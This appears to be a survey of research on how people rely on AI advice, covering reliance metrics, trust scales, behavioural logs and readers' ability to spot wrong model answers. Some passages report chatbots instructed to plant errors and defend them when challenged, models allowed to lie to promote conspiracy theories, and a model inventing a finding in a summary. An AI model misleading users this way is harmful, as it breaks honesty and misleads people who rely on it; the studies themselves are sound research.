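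That reading seems too generous. An RSR of 71.9% means that people switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice (29.6%). Someone who switched at random on 30% of disagreements would get about the same two ratios. Random switching always gives ratios that add up to about 1, so the amount by which the sum exceeds 1 is more informative than either ratio alone. Here the sum was 1.01. It was 1.08 in a second group, for whom the software highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict. Highlighting may have helped a little, but these participants mostly kept their first answer.

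An intervention can also improve one ratio at the expense of the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples made people more likely to switch to right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. A single combined score can hide this trade-off. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by two to four percentage points, but found no sign that people got better at telling right advice from wrong. People followed the advice somewhat more, and if advice is right more often than not, following it more raises the score by itself.

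The Schemmer ratios require people to decide before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 reviewed experiments. Deciding first changes the behaviour that researchers want to measure, because people may stick to an answer they have already given. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this lowered the RAIR they measured. Most people also don't use chatbots this way. Someone who asks a model to explain a tax rule usually has no first answer to switch from, and the reply may be partly right, which doesn't fit a measure based on accepting or rejecting advice.

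### Too much reliance or too little discrimination

Emil could do better by following the model more often, since it is right in most of their disagreements, or by getting better at choosing when to follow it. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, worked out how much of a person's lost score comes from how often they follow the model and how much comes from which cases they follow it in. They object to judging reliance case by case after the fact, because following advice that is 95% reliable can be the right decision even when the advice turns out to be wrong.

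They also point to a contradiction in how researchers often read their results. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more. But most of their errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should have followed it less.

Guo and colleagues define the *reliance level* as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. They then compare the person's score with three others:

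- The *baseline* is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following oneself.
- The *benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did, but picks the best occasions for it.

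The losses are fractions of the distance between baseline and benchmark:

reliance loss = (benchmark − mis-reliant benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (mis-reliant benchmark − person's score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Emil's baseline is 70, the score he would get by always following the model. If the questions contain enough information to settle every disagreement, his benchmark is 90, because he and the model were both wrong on the same ten questions. An ideal decision-maker who could follow the model in only 20 of the 50 disagreements would score 80, and Emil scored 70. His reliance loss is (90 − 80) ÷ 20 = 0.5 and his discrimination loss is (80 − 70) ÷ 20 = 0.5. Persuading him to trust the model more would address only half of the problem. Dina has the same reliance loss and no discrimination loss.

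Guo and colleagues applied this distinction to an earlier experiment. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from an American law school admission test, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations did not improve the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people followed the AI more often than was ideal, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. These participants needed help telling good advice from bad, so a general warning to be more careful would presumably have done little for them.

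In another experiment, on hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have given better results than almost anything they did. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human's opinion, so the experiment had little chance of showing that people and AI do better together than the AI alone.

The benchmark is the weak point of the method. Almost every question in these experiments is unique, so the researchers can't observe how often the AI is right on questions like it. The main analysis treats the ideal decision-maker as if it could have known the recorded outcomes. This exaggerates how well anyone could have done, so some of the "discrimination loss" may be errors that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more cautious benchmark that groups similar cases, and their conclusions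 held.

### Why trust scales and behaviour diverge

Questionnaires are much cheaper than the other methods. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) reports that many of the scales derive from a 12-item checklist that Jian and colleagues wrote for automation, which covers topics such as deceit, reliability and integrity. Researchers who reword such a scale for AI rarely check that it still measures the same thing.

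In *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), scores on a 12-item scale and its three-item short form changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and the short form predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. Actual behaviour is harder to predict. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), questionnaire scores had a correlation of 0.43 with how often participants followed the AI's advice, which is respectable for a questionnaire but accounts for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

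One reason for the mismatch is that questionnaires measure people's overall impression of a system, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. Someone can accept a chatbot's recipe but double-check its arithmetic without changing her opinion of it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) cites an experiment in which the complexity and uncertainty of the task affected how much people relied on AI but not how much they trusted it.

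People also rely on systems they don't much trust, and not only to save time. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI, citing its made-up facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on it more than on human experts, even though they trusted the experts more. They found it socially harder to approach an expert than to ask a chatbot. Interviews cannot show how common this is.

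The items can be a poor match for the decision. One of the four items that Schemmer and colleagues used was "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", which has little to do with judging whether a hotel review is fake. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured several kinds of trust in a chatbot separately and found that only trust in its competence predicted reliance, though the evidence for that was weak (p = 0.04).

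Even a perfect trust scale could not show whether people rely on a system appropriately. In the hotel review experiment, participants with higher trust were slightly more likely to switch to correct advice and slightly less likely to resist wrong advice. They seem to have followed advice more often whether it was right or wrong.

### Behavioural signs in logs

Most behavioural measures compare people's final decisions with the right answers, but a long conversation with a chatbot may not produce a single decision to score. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, therefore looked for signs of over-reliance in how people work. They gave 77 people from two universities a chatbot based on GPT-4 and three tasks: ranking survival items for an emergency on the moon or in the desert, summarising a scientific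 article, and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give wrong information, including 11 errors about the article and 20 about the trip, and to defend it if challenged.

For the article and the trip, a participant's over-reliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the final text. For the ranking, it was how much worse the participant did with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar segments, and checked which groups came mostly from people with high or low scores.

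Five patterns emerged:

- **Copying and pasting:** When planning the trip, heavy over-reliers typically pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Others pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the text afterwards.
- **Reading the task first:** People with low over-reliance often spent time at the start reading the task page before they turned to the chatbot.
- **Going back to the chatbot:** In the ranking task, heavy over-reliers looked at the chatbot's answer again for each item they placed. Others read it once and then ranked the items themselves.
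- **Rough or fine editing:** When summarising, heavy over-reliers scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text, while others changed particular words.
- **Hesitating, then asking the chatbot:** Some heavy over-reliers paused for a long time and typed an objection, such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They put it to the same chatbot that had made the error, and it talked them round.

The last pattern looks like critical thinking from the outside, but it is also the least certain, because it comes from nine participants in one task. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) supports the general point that a log can show that someone checked an answer without showing that the check was independent. In that experiment, 87% of participants used at least one fact-checking tool, but some still relied on the chatbot, and some used it to verify other sources.

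None of the five patterns proves over-reliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task, and people in a hurry will paste more and read less. The chatbot was also designed to make errors. With a model that is nearly always right, the same quick pasting could be a sensible way to save time. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and say they have too little data to build a model that predicts over-reliance.

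Logs of real conversations avoid an artificial setting but usually don't include the correct answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* used a language model to label users' replies in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chats. Of the 368,644 replies that followed a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% asked the chatbot to support what it had written ("checking") or disputed it ("challenging"). A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the sampled checking labels and 92% of the sampled challenging labels, but the review did not measure how many such replies the model had missed.

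In the other 71.3% of replies, users continued without visible objection. Some may have looked the answer up in another tab, which the logs do not record, and many of the answers were presumably correct. The figure is therefore a rate of acceptance, and calculating a rate of over-reliance would require checking which answers were correct.

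## Can readers tell a right answer from a wrong one?

In the most thorough experiment on this question, readers did only slightly better than chance. Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from three language models and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own probabilities were much better than the readers' estimates at separating right answers from wrong ones. Other studies have looked at medical advice, programming help and conspiracy theories. Most also suggest that readers are easy to mislead, though in some results readers did better than the headlines suggest.

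### An experiment with 301 readers

Steyvers and colleagues recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant saw 40 questions one at a time, each with a model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Most answers came with an explanation.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, answered short trivia questions. All three are now far behind the best models.

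For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's confidence using the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D. If C had the highest probability, at 46%, the model's answer was C and its confidence was 0.46. Trivia answers don't come from a fixed list, so the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence. Participants didn't see any of these numbers and had to rely on the text.

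The researchers ran each model on thousands of questions, then kept about 350 on which its confidence was spread as evenly as possible from low to high. This gave them plenty of wrong answers to study, but it made the models look less accurate than they were. GPT-4o mini got 85% of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. GPT-3.5 fell from 63% to 55%, and PaLM 2 from 51% to 50%.

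The first 122 participants read ordinary explanations, which the models wrote without instructions about tone or length. In the table of their results, AUC measures discrimination between right and wrong answers (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), and ECE measures calibration error (0 is perfect).

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 55% | 50% | 63% |
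| AUC, model confidence | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC, human confidence | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| ECE, model confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, human confidence | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |

In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from GPT-3.5, the model's own confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time. Readers rated the right answer higher about 59% of the time. The result was nearly the same for all three models, even though the questions and participants differed.

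The readers' true figure may be a little higher, because the researchers' published formula gives no credit for ties. But ties are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because readers would have had to rate both answers the same in roughly 30% to 40% of the pairs.

The calibration results are less consistent. Readers clearly overrated GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and their calibration error was about 0.15 higher than the models'. For GPT-4o mini the difference was only 0.024, which seems to conflict with the paper's statement that the models' error was much lower in every case. The errors still differed in kind, since GPT-4o mini tended to be underconfident about its trivia answers while its readers were often overconfident. On a measure that counts only overconfidence, the model scored 0.008 and its readers 0.084.

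Some of the overconfidence also comes from how the researchers chose the questions. A reader who knew that GPT-4o mini gets 85% of ordinary trivia questions right, and so rated every answer at 85%, would be perfectly calibrated on ordinary trivia but 22 points too high in this experiment. The choice of questions affects the discrimination result less, because AUC depends only on how readers rank the answers. Still, answers to the selected questions were harder to rank, and the model's own AUC was 0.78 on them, compared with 0.85 on the full set of trivia questions.

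Steyvers and colleagues suggest that the explanations conveyed so little of what the probabilities did because, once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. They compare this to the way people see mostly the merits of an option after choosing it. They also suspect that post-training contributes, since people prefer detailed explanations and models learn to supply them.

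The design may have added to the problem. For the multiple-choice questions, the prompt stated the answer and asked the model to explain it, which tends to encourage a one-sided explanation. Many newer models reason before they answer, and that reasoning might show readers more signs of doubt, or it might only give them more text to read.

### Longer explanations and surer wording

Another 179 participants read altered explanations. For each question, the researchers had the model write that it was "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure" of its answer, in explanations of three lengths. The long explanations typically had 115 words for GPT-3.5, 64 for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. The short ones had 24 to 34 words. The shortest had about nine and gave no reasons, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

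Each participant saw only one version of a given question, and the researchers balanced the versions across questions. At this stage, the wording was unrelated to the model's actual confidence, so an answer could be worded as unsure even when that confidence was extremely high.

For all three models, readers gave the lowest ratings to "not sure" wording and the highest to "sure" wording. They also rated long explanations higher than short ones, and short explanations higher than the bare nine-word statements.

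The extra text did not help them find the errors. Readers had an average AUC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements, and the data fit "no difference" about four times better than they fit a difference. So a person who read a hundred words of reasoning was no better at spotting a wrong answer than a person who read no reasoning at all. (Both figures are lower than the 0.59 for ordinary explanations, probably because the arbitrary wording pushed people's ratings up and down at random.)

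Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people processed the explanations at a shallow level and used length as a cue. That fits the data but sounds too critical of readers. People who can't follow an argument in physics might reasonably guess that a longer explanation is more likely to be right. The guess didn't help them in this experiment because the researchers had set the length. Whether longer answers are more often right in ordinary use, where length varies on its own, is a separate question.

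One physics question shows why careful reading might not have helped. A 1.5 kg cart hits a 0.5 kg cart and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity, but its short "sure" explanation said that velocity is "conserved in collisions". That is false, because momentum is the quantity conserved. A reader who knew enough physics to notice the error would have had a good reason to lower her rating of a correct answer.

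The short "not sure" explanation of the same answer was worse. It started by doubting velocity and ended by naming another option, linear momentum, as correct. The instruction to sound unsure changed the content as well as the tone, so the lower ratings for "not sure" may partly reflect worse arguments. The nine-word statements avoid this problem because they contain no argument.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

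Since readers respond to wording, an obvious remedy is to have the model write "I am not sure" when its probabilities are low and "I am sure" when they are high. Steyvers and colleagues tested this using ratings they already had, keeping only those in which the wording matched the model's confidence.

For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" up to a confidence of 0.65, "somewhat sure" from there to 0.75, and "sure" above that. If GPT-3.5 had a confidence of 0.5 in an answer, for example, the researchers kept only the ratings from participants who had read a "not sure" explanation and dropped those from participants who had read a "somewhat sure" or "sure" one. The remaining ratings resemble data from people using a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence, although no participant had used one.

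Both gaps narrowed. Readers' AUC rose and their calibration error fell for all three models:

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |
| ECE, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |

These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same ratings they then reported. For GPT-3.5, the average over all the cutoffs they tried was an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203, so a little over half of the improvement does not depend on picking good cutoffs. Another 81 people read explanations that GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had rewritten in a more confident or less confident tone. Selecting ratings the same way gave similar gains, with AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689, so the gains are less likely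 to come from a quirk of the original prompts.

The phrase at the start of the explanation now reflected the model's probabilities, and readers most likely improved by following that phrase. The evidence almost rules out the other explanation, that they became better at judging the answers themselves.

Readers may not have become any better at judging the arguments themselves. Wording that matches the model's confidence is still useful, but it can only help readers tell right answers from wrong ones as well as that confidence does, and the models' own AUC was between 0.75 and 0.78.

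A live test could turn out better or worse than the simulation. People who often saw "I am not sure" above wrong answers might learn to take it seriously, or they might get tired of it. The participants had no chance to do either, because the wording they saw was unrelated to the model's confidence and nobody told them which answers were right.

### Why better ratings did not lead to better answers

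Participants who saw multiple-choice questions also chose an answer themselves after rating the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When the answers came from GPT-3.5, participants got 51% of the questions right and the model got 52%. With PaLM 2, participants got 45% right and the model got 47%.

When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer to those questions was right 39% of the time. Overruling it therefore slightly lowered their accuracy. But they knew something about the questions, because someone who rejected the model's answer and picked one of the other three options at random would have been right only about 20% of the time (a third of the remaining 61%).

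The same arithmetic helps explain why matched wording improved people's ratings but not their answers. If a reader correctly concludes that the model's answer has only a 40% chance of being right, and she has no idea which of the three other options is best, she should still choose the model's answer, because each of the others has only a 20% chance as far as she knows. Steyvers and colleagues attribute the result to participants' lack of independent knowledge, which is surely the main reason, but the multiple-choice format also matters. On a yes-or-no question, a reader who concluded that the model was probably wrong could choose the other answer.

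Outside an experiment, a user who doubts an answer can look it up or ask someone. The experiment could not measure how much being better at telling right answers from wrong ones would help users in that situation.

### Medical advice and programming help

Exam questions and trivia are not what most people worry about when they worry about chatbots. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared people's ratings of doctors' replies to medical questions with their ratings of AI replies of high and low accuracy. The average ratings were:

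| | Trustworthiness | Completeness and satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| High-accuracy AI | 4.26 | 4.03 |
| Low-accuracy AI | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Doctors | 3.85 | 3.55 |

Participants rated the high-accuracy AI replies significantly higher than the doctors' replies on both scales. Worryingly, the low-accuracy AI replies also scored slightly higher than the doctors', though that difference could be due to chance.

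Comparing the two sets of AI replies is a better test of whether readers can detect errors. The accurate replies scored higher on both scales, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If the ratings followed a bell curve, this would correspond to an AUC of about 0.56, close to what Steyvers and colleagues found with different questions. The match with their result is only rough, because a rating of trustworthiness is not an estimate of the probability that a reply is right. But both studies suggest that readers can tell accurate replies from inaccurate ones only slightly better than chance, which is not well enough to help much with a decision about treatment.

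Readers did better in an earlier study of programming answers. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) analysed ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers and judged 77% verbose. Participants in a user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were comprehensive and well written, and overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time.

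Readers missed the errors 39% of the time and noticed them 61% of the time. The 61% can't be compared directly with an AUC, because a detection rate leaves out false alarms. The 52% error rate is now mainly of historical interest, since models have become far better at programming. The 39% miss rate may be less outdated, because the obvious mistakes may disappear first as models improve, and the remaining errors could be harder to notice than those of 2023.

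### Models with instructions to mislead

The wrong answers in these studies were mistakes, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate falsehoods from much newer models in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers instructed the model to argue either for or against the theory and allowed it to lie.

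Both kinds of conversation changed people's beliefs substantially, and the researchers found that the truth was not consistently more persuasive. Participants whose chatbot had promoted the conspiracy theory rated it more informative and collaborative than the other participants rated theirs, and they reported greater trust in AI.

There is an older argument that people are not gullible, because strong arguments persuade them more than weak ones do. The result doesn't necessarily contradict this. Earlier work suggests that language models persuade by supplying a lot of relevant evidence, and readers who can't check that evidence may be unable to tell a strong case from an invented one. The participants were also undecided, and false arguments probably work best on undecided people.

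The truth did have some advantages. Large changes in belief were more common when the conversation argued against the theories, and a later correction could undo the effect of a misleading conversation. Accurate conversations also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote, while misleading ones had little effect on them, possibly because people are more careful about what they share than about what they half believe.

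The most effective safeguards were in the models themselves. An instruction to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to do so. This is good news for people who use such a model in its ordinary form, but the study is a poor guide to how often people are misled in practice, because the researchers had asked the models to lie.

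### Fluent, confident and human-like answers

When readers can't check the content of an answer, they use cues such as length and fluency. In one study, people rated an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, a page on Radboud University's research.

The tie suggests that people noticed at least some of the errors, but that the chatbot's fluency made up for them. If people had missed every error and liked the eloquence, they would have preferred the eloquent chatbot. A tie would also result if neither fluency nor accuracy mattered to them, but the university attributes the result to fluent language.

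Confident wording has a similar effect. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a master's thesis by Cecilie Ellegaard Jacobsen, Emma Holtegaard Hansen and Tania Argot at Aalborg University. They had 24 people ask a chatbot based on ChatGPT 20 yes-or-no questions, which it answered either confidently or with doubt. When it sounded confident, participants found its answers more credible, thought it more competent, and more often chose it as their main source.

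This agrees with the much larger Irvine experiment, but some of the Danish participants distrusted the chatbot when it sounded too sure of itself and gave no support for its answer, and some found it more honest when it admitted doubt. Some people can therefore respond to confident wording in the opposite way from the average. The participants could also see Google's top search result, and they often trusted it more than the chatbot even when the two gave the same answer.

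Readers seem to rely on such cues more when the material is difficult. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues had people evaluate answers from several models in three rounds of increasing difficulty. The evaluators often confused correctness with other qualities, such as relevance and consistency. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on the form of an answer and missed well-formed errors. But the researchers also changed the rating method from round to round, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

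A chatbot's fluent, responsive text can also give the impression that there is a mind behind it. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for this impression, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. They think people may have it even when they know they are talking to a computer. McVerry (2026) also reports, in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, that people trust a more conversational chatbot more, even when it is wrong.

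The kind of mind people think a chatbot has can affect whether they take its advice. Psychologists separate *agency*, which includes planning and self-control, from *experience*, which includes feeling pain or pleasure. Someone can think a chatbot is clever without thinking it feels anything, and only the belief that it is clever gives an obvious reason to take its advice. Believing that it has feelings might make a person fond of it, or make it seem less like a reliable machine.

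The evidence that human-likeness leads people to accept wrong answers is weaker than the evidence on length and wording. The Aalborg students varied human-likeness by having the chatbot call itself "I" or "the system". They concluded that some personality can increase trust but too much can seem untrustworthy, which is plausible but based on only 24 people.

### When knowing the subject helps

In April 2026 the researcher Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise one of his own papers, and Claude wrote that poetry boosts memory by 27%. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the paper as a study of poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups. The paper had not looked at memory and did not contain that figure. The summary also gave the wrong year.

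Illingworth thinks he would not have caught the error in someone else's paper. The summary was well written, and he points out that an exact figure makes a sentence feel as if somebody has checked it. Precision may influence readers much as length does, though one anecdote can't establish that. He caught the error because he knew that particular fact. A specialist in science communication who had never read the paper might have found the claim a little surprising and still believed it.

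General familiarity with a subject may help much less. Steyvers and colleagues asked participants to estimate, for each topic, how well they would do on questions like the ones they had seen. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half right had an AUC of 0.600, and the rest had 0.579. The two groups' calibration errors were 0.289 and 0.292. These differences were too small to show that the more confident group judged better, and the results for PaLM 2 were similar.

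But the study compared people by how much they thought they knew and did not test their actual knowledge. The typical participant expected to get only 30% to 45% right, depending on the topic, so few of them can have been experts. A physics teacher would probably have seen that velocity is not conserved in a collision, and an experiment with physics teachers could give a very different result.

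## Can people predict what a model will get right?

Checking each answer takes work, so most users also form a picture of what a model is good at and use it to decide what to ask next. They seem to do this systematically, using much the same rules they would apply to a person. These rules often fit models badly, though it is less clear how much this harms users.

### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this inference the *human generalization function*. Let b(x) be a person's belief, as a probability, that a model will answer question x correctly. The person then sees whether the model got a different question, x′, right or wrong. The function gives the new belief, b(x | x′), and

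change in belief = b(x | x′) − b(x)

To measure how people's predictions change, researchers asked people on Prolific how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had done on another question, and asked again. The survey didn't name a model, so it didn't measure how hearing that a model is especially capable affects predictions. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, which cover subjects from law and chemistry to logic puzzles.

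For most randomly chosen pairs, people did not change their belief, which is sensible because a correct answer about a TV sitcom is little evidence of skill at arithmetic. But this made useful pairs hard to find among the more than 260 million ordered pairs that 16,347 questions can form. Vafa and colleagues therefore collected data in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's beliefs, and took most of the next batch from the top tenth of its predictions. They collected 18,972 examples in total. Because this method favours pairs that people see as related, the collection can't be used to estimate how often people generalise in ordinary use.

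BERT learned to predict fairly well when people's beliefs would change, with an AUC of 0.81 on 492 new pairs of questions. A simpler method scored 0.60 using only whether the model had got the earlier question right, and 0.69 when it also used whether both questions came from the same task. People's inferences therefore follow patterns that depend on what the questions are about. GPT-4 scored only 0.64, but it saw ten examples, whereas BERT had trained on 18,480. It seems premature to suggest from GPT-4's score, as Vafa and colleagues do, that larger models lose some of the information needed to predict these inferences.

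Wrong answers influenced people's beliefs more than right ones. For random pairs, BERT estimated that the chance of a belief changing was 46% on average after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. One participant explained a change by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question".

### A pair of questions

Llama-2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, correctly answered an economics question about someone who has an income of $10,000, spends $8,000, and would save $10 of every extra $100. One wrong option gave the marginal propensity to consume, the share of extra income that is spent, as 0.80, which is the share of current income spent. The correct figure is 0.90, because the person would spend $90 of each extra $100.

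People who saw a correct answer to this question became more confident that the model could also work out

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

Llama-2 got this problem wrong. The left half is 8 − 5 = 3 and the right half is −2 + 3 − 7 = −6, so the answer is −3.

Suppose a shopkeeper gives the model a task only when she is at least 75% sure it will succeed, and she thinks it has a 70% chance of getting the sum right. After seeing it answer the economics question correctly, she raises her estimate to 80% and gives it the sum, which it gets wrong. If it had also failed the economics question, she would have used a calculator. Her inference would have been good for a person, because most people who understand marginal propensities can do arithmetic. It fails here because skills that go together in people may not go together in a model, which is also why exams can miss potemkin understanding.

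Some failures are even harder to predict. For example, Llama-2 correctly tracked three people swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed to do so in another with almost the same wording.

### When a better model misleads more

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two imaginary models. Both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people normally learn first. B is therefore at least as good as A on every question. After trying both, a user correctly decides that A is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly decides that B can do any mathematics. If he gives B equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus questions, a third of its answers will be wrong, while A's will all be right because he gives it only arithmetic.

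He may still prefer B, since it also does his multivariable calculus. It depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If one wrong answer does α times as much harm as a right answer does good, he should use the model only when he thinks its chance of being right is at least α ÷ (1 + α). That is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Vafa and colleagues score people's expectations in the same way:

score = b if the model is right, and α × (1 − b) if it is wrong

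The researchers add up the scores and divide by the highest possible total. They compared eight models using 500 sampled pairs of questions and beliefs simulated with BERT. At the 50% threshold, GPT-4 came first with 0.569 and the much smaller Alpaca came last with 0.466. At the 99% threshold, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 came last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that larger models can create false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences.

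The effect is small, and the scoring rule limits what we can conclude from it. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt, on average, that a model will correctly answer the questions it gets wrong. This doubt was nearly the same for both models, with the simulated people giving each a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it went on to fail. Failing fewer questions also barely improves GPT-4's score. So GPT-4's errors were slightly harder to predict, but a cautious person could still have been better off using GPT-4 than Alpaca.

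In a smaller comparison, people predicted answers from humans and models on school chemistry and logic puzzles. Their expectations matched the humans' accuracy better than the models'. This may be because people learn to predict performance from experience with other people and apply the same rules to machines.

### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit *human projection*. In their account, people assume that an AI has a general level of ability in a subject, and that tasks are hard for it partly because they are hard for humans:

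perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for AI

The degree of projection, λ, ranges from 0 to 1. If people project in this way, an AI's reputation should fall more when it fails an easy problem than when it fails a hard one, and rise more when it solves a hard problem than when it solves an easy one.

The researchers tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from international school mathematics tests. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems overall, and about the same share at every level of difficulty.

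The 911 people who predicted the model's performance expected it to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. Their average prediction of 80% was nearly right, but they misjudged how its performance varied with difficulty. They also changed their expectations in the way Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted. The fitted results imply that when the model solved a hard problem, people's expectations rose by about 13 percentage points more than when it solved an easy one. When it failed an easy problem, their expectations fell by about 5 points more than when it failed a hard one.

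In another experiment, 117 people repeatedly chose whether to give a problem to a human or an AI, and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to give the easy problems to humans and the hard ones to the AI, which would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% if the AI got every problem.

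After 60 rounds, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". The share who chose the best policy was 55% with the chatbot version and 73% with the black box. These percentages are rough because each group had fewer than 60 people, but the experiment suggests that making software seem human can make it harder for people to learn where it works.

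Dreyfuss and Raux also showed parents and expectant parents useless answers from Dewey, a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Some of the errors were easier to understand than others. For example, a chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where in the car to install one, or it might recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake. Participants who saw the more understandable kind of error were more likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles (49%, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind).

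Few people in either group went on to use Dewey (3.3% and 1.3%, or about 15 and 6 people). Most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so the researchers think people read too much into the strange errors. That is plausible, though a parent who had seen only failures had little reason to think the other answers were good.

People may also be slow to give up the idea that an AI has a single general ability. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not.

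### Do models still fail at easy things?

Projection misleads people only to the extent that different tasks are hard for humans and models. A larger study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024), tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting text. Accuracy generally fell as the tasks got harder for people, so human difficulty was a useful guide to what the models would get right. ChatGPT 3.5's flat results may differ partly because school problems vary much less in difficulty than sums of 1 to 100 digits.

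Zhou and colleagues found almost no level of difficulty, however low, at which users could stop checking the models' answers. One exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Overall, the models solved some very hard problems but failed some very simple ones. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard tasks and showed no clear gain on easy ones.

The larger and more heavily trained models also declined fewer questions. Early models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, so users could tell they had failed. Later models usually gave an answer that looked sensible, and the share of wrong answers rose along with the share of right ones. These later models were not much more likely to decline hard questions than easy ones.

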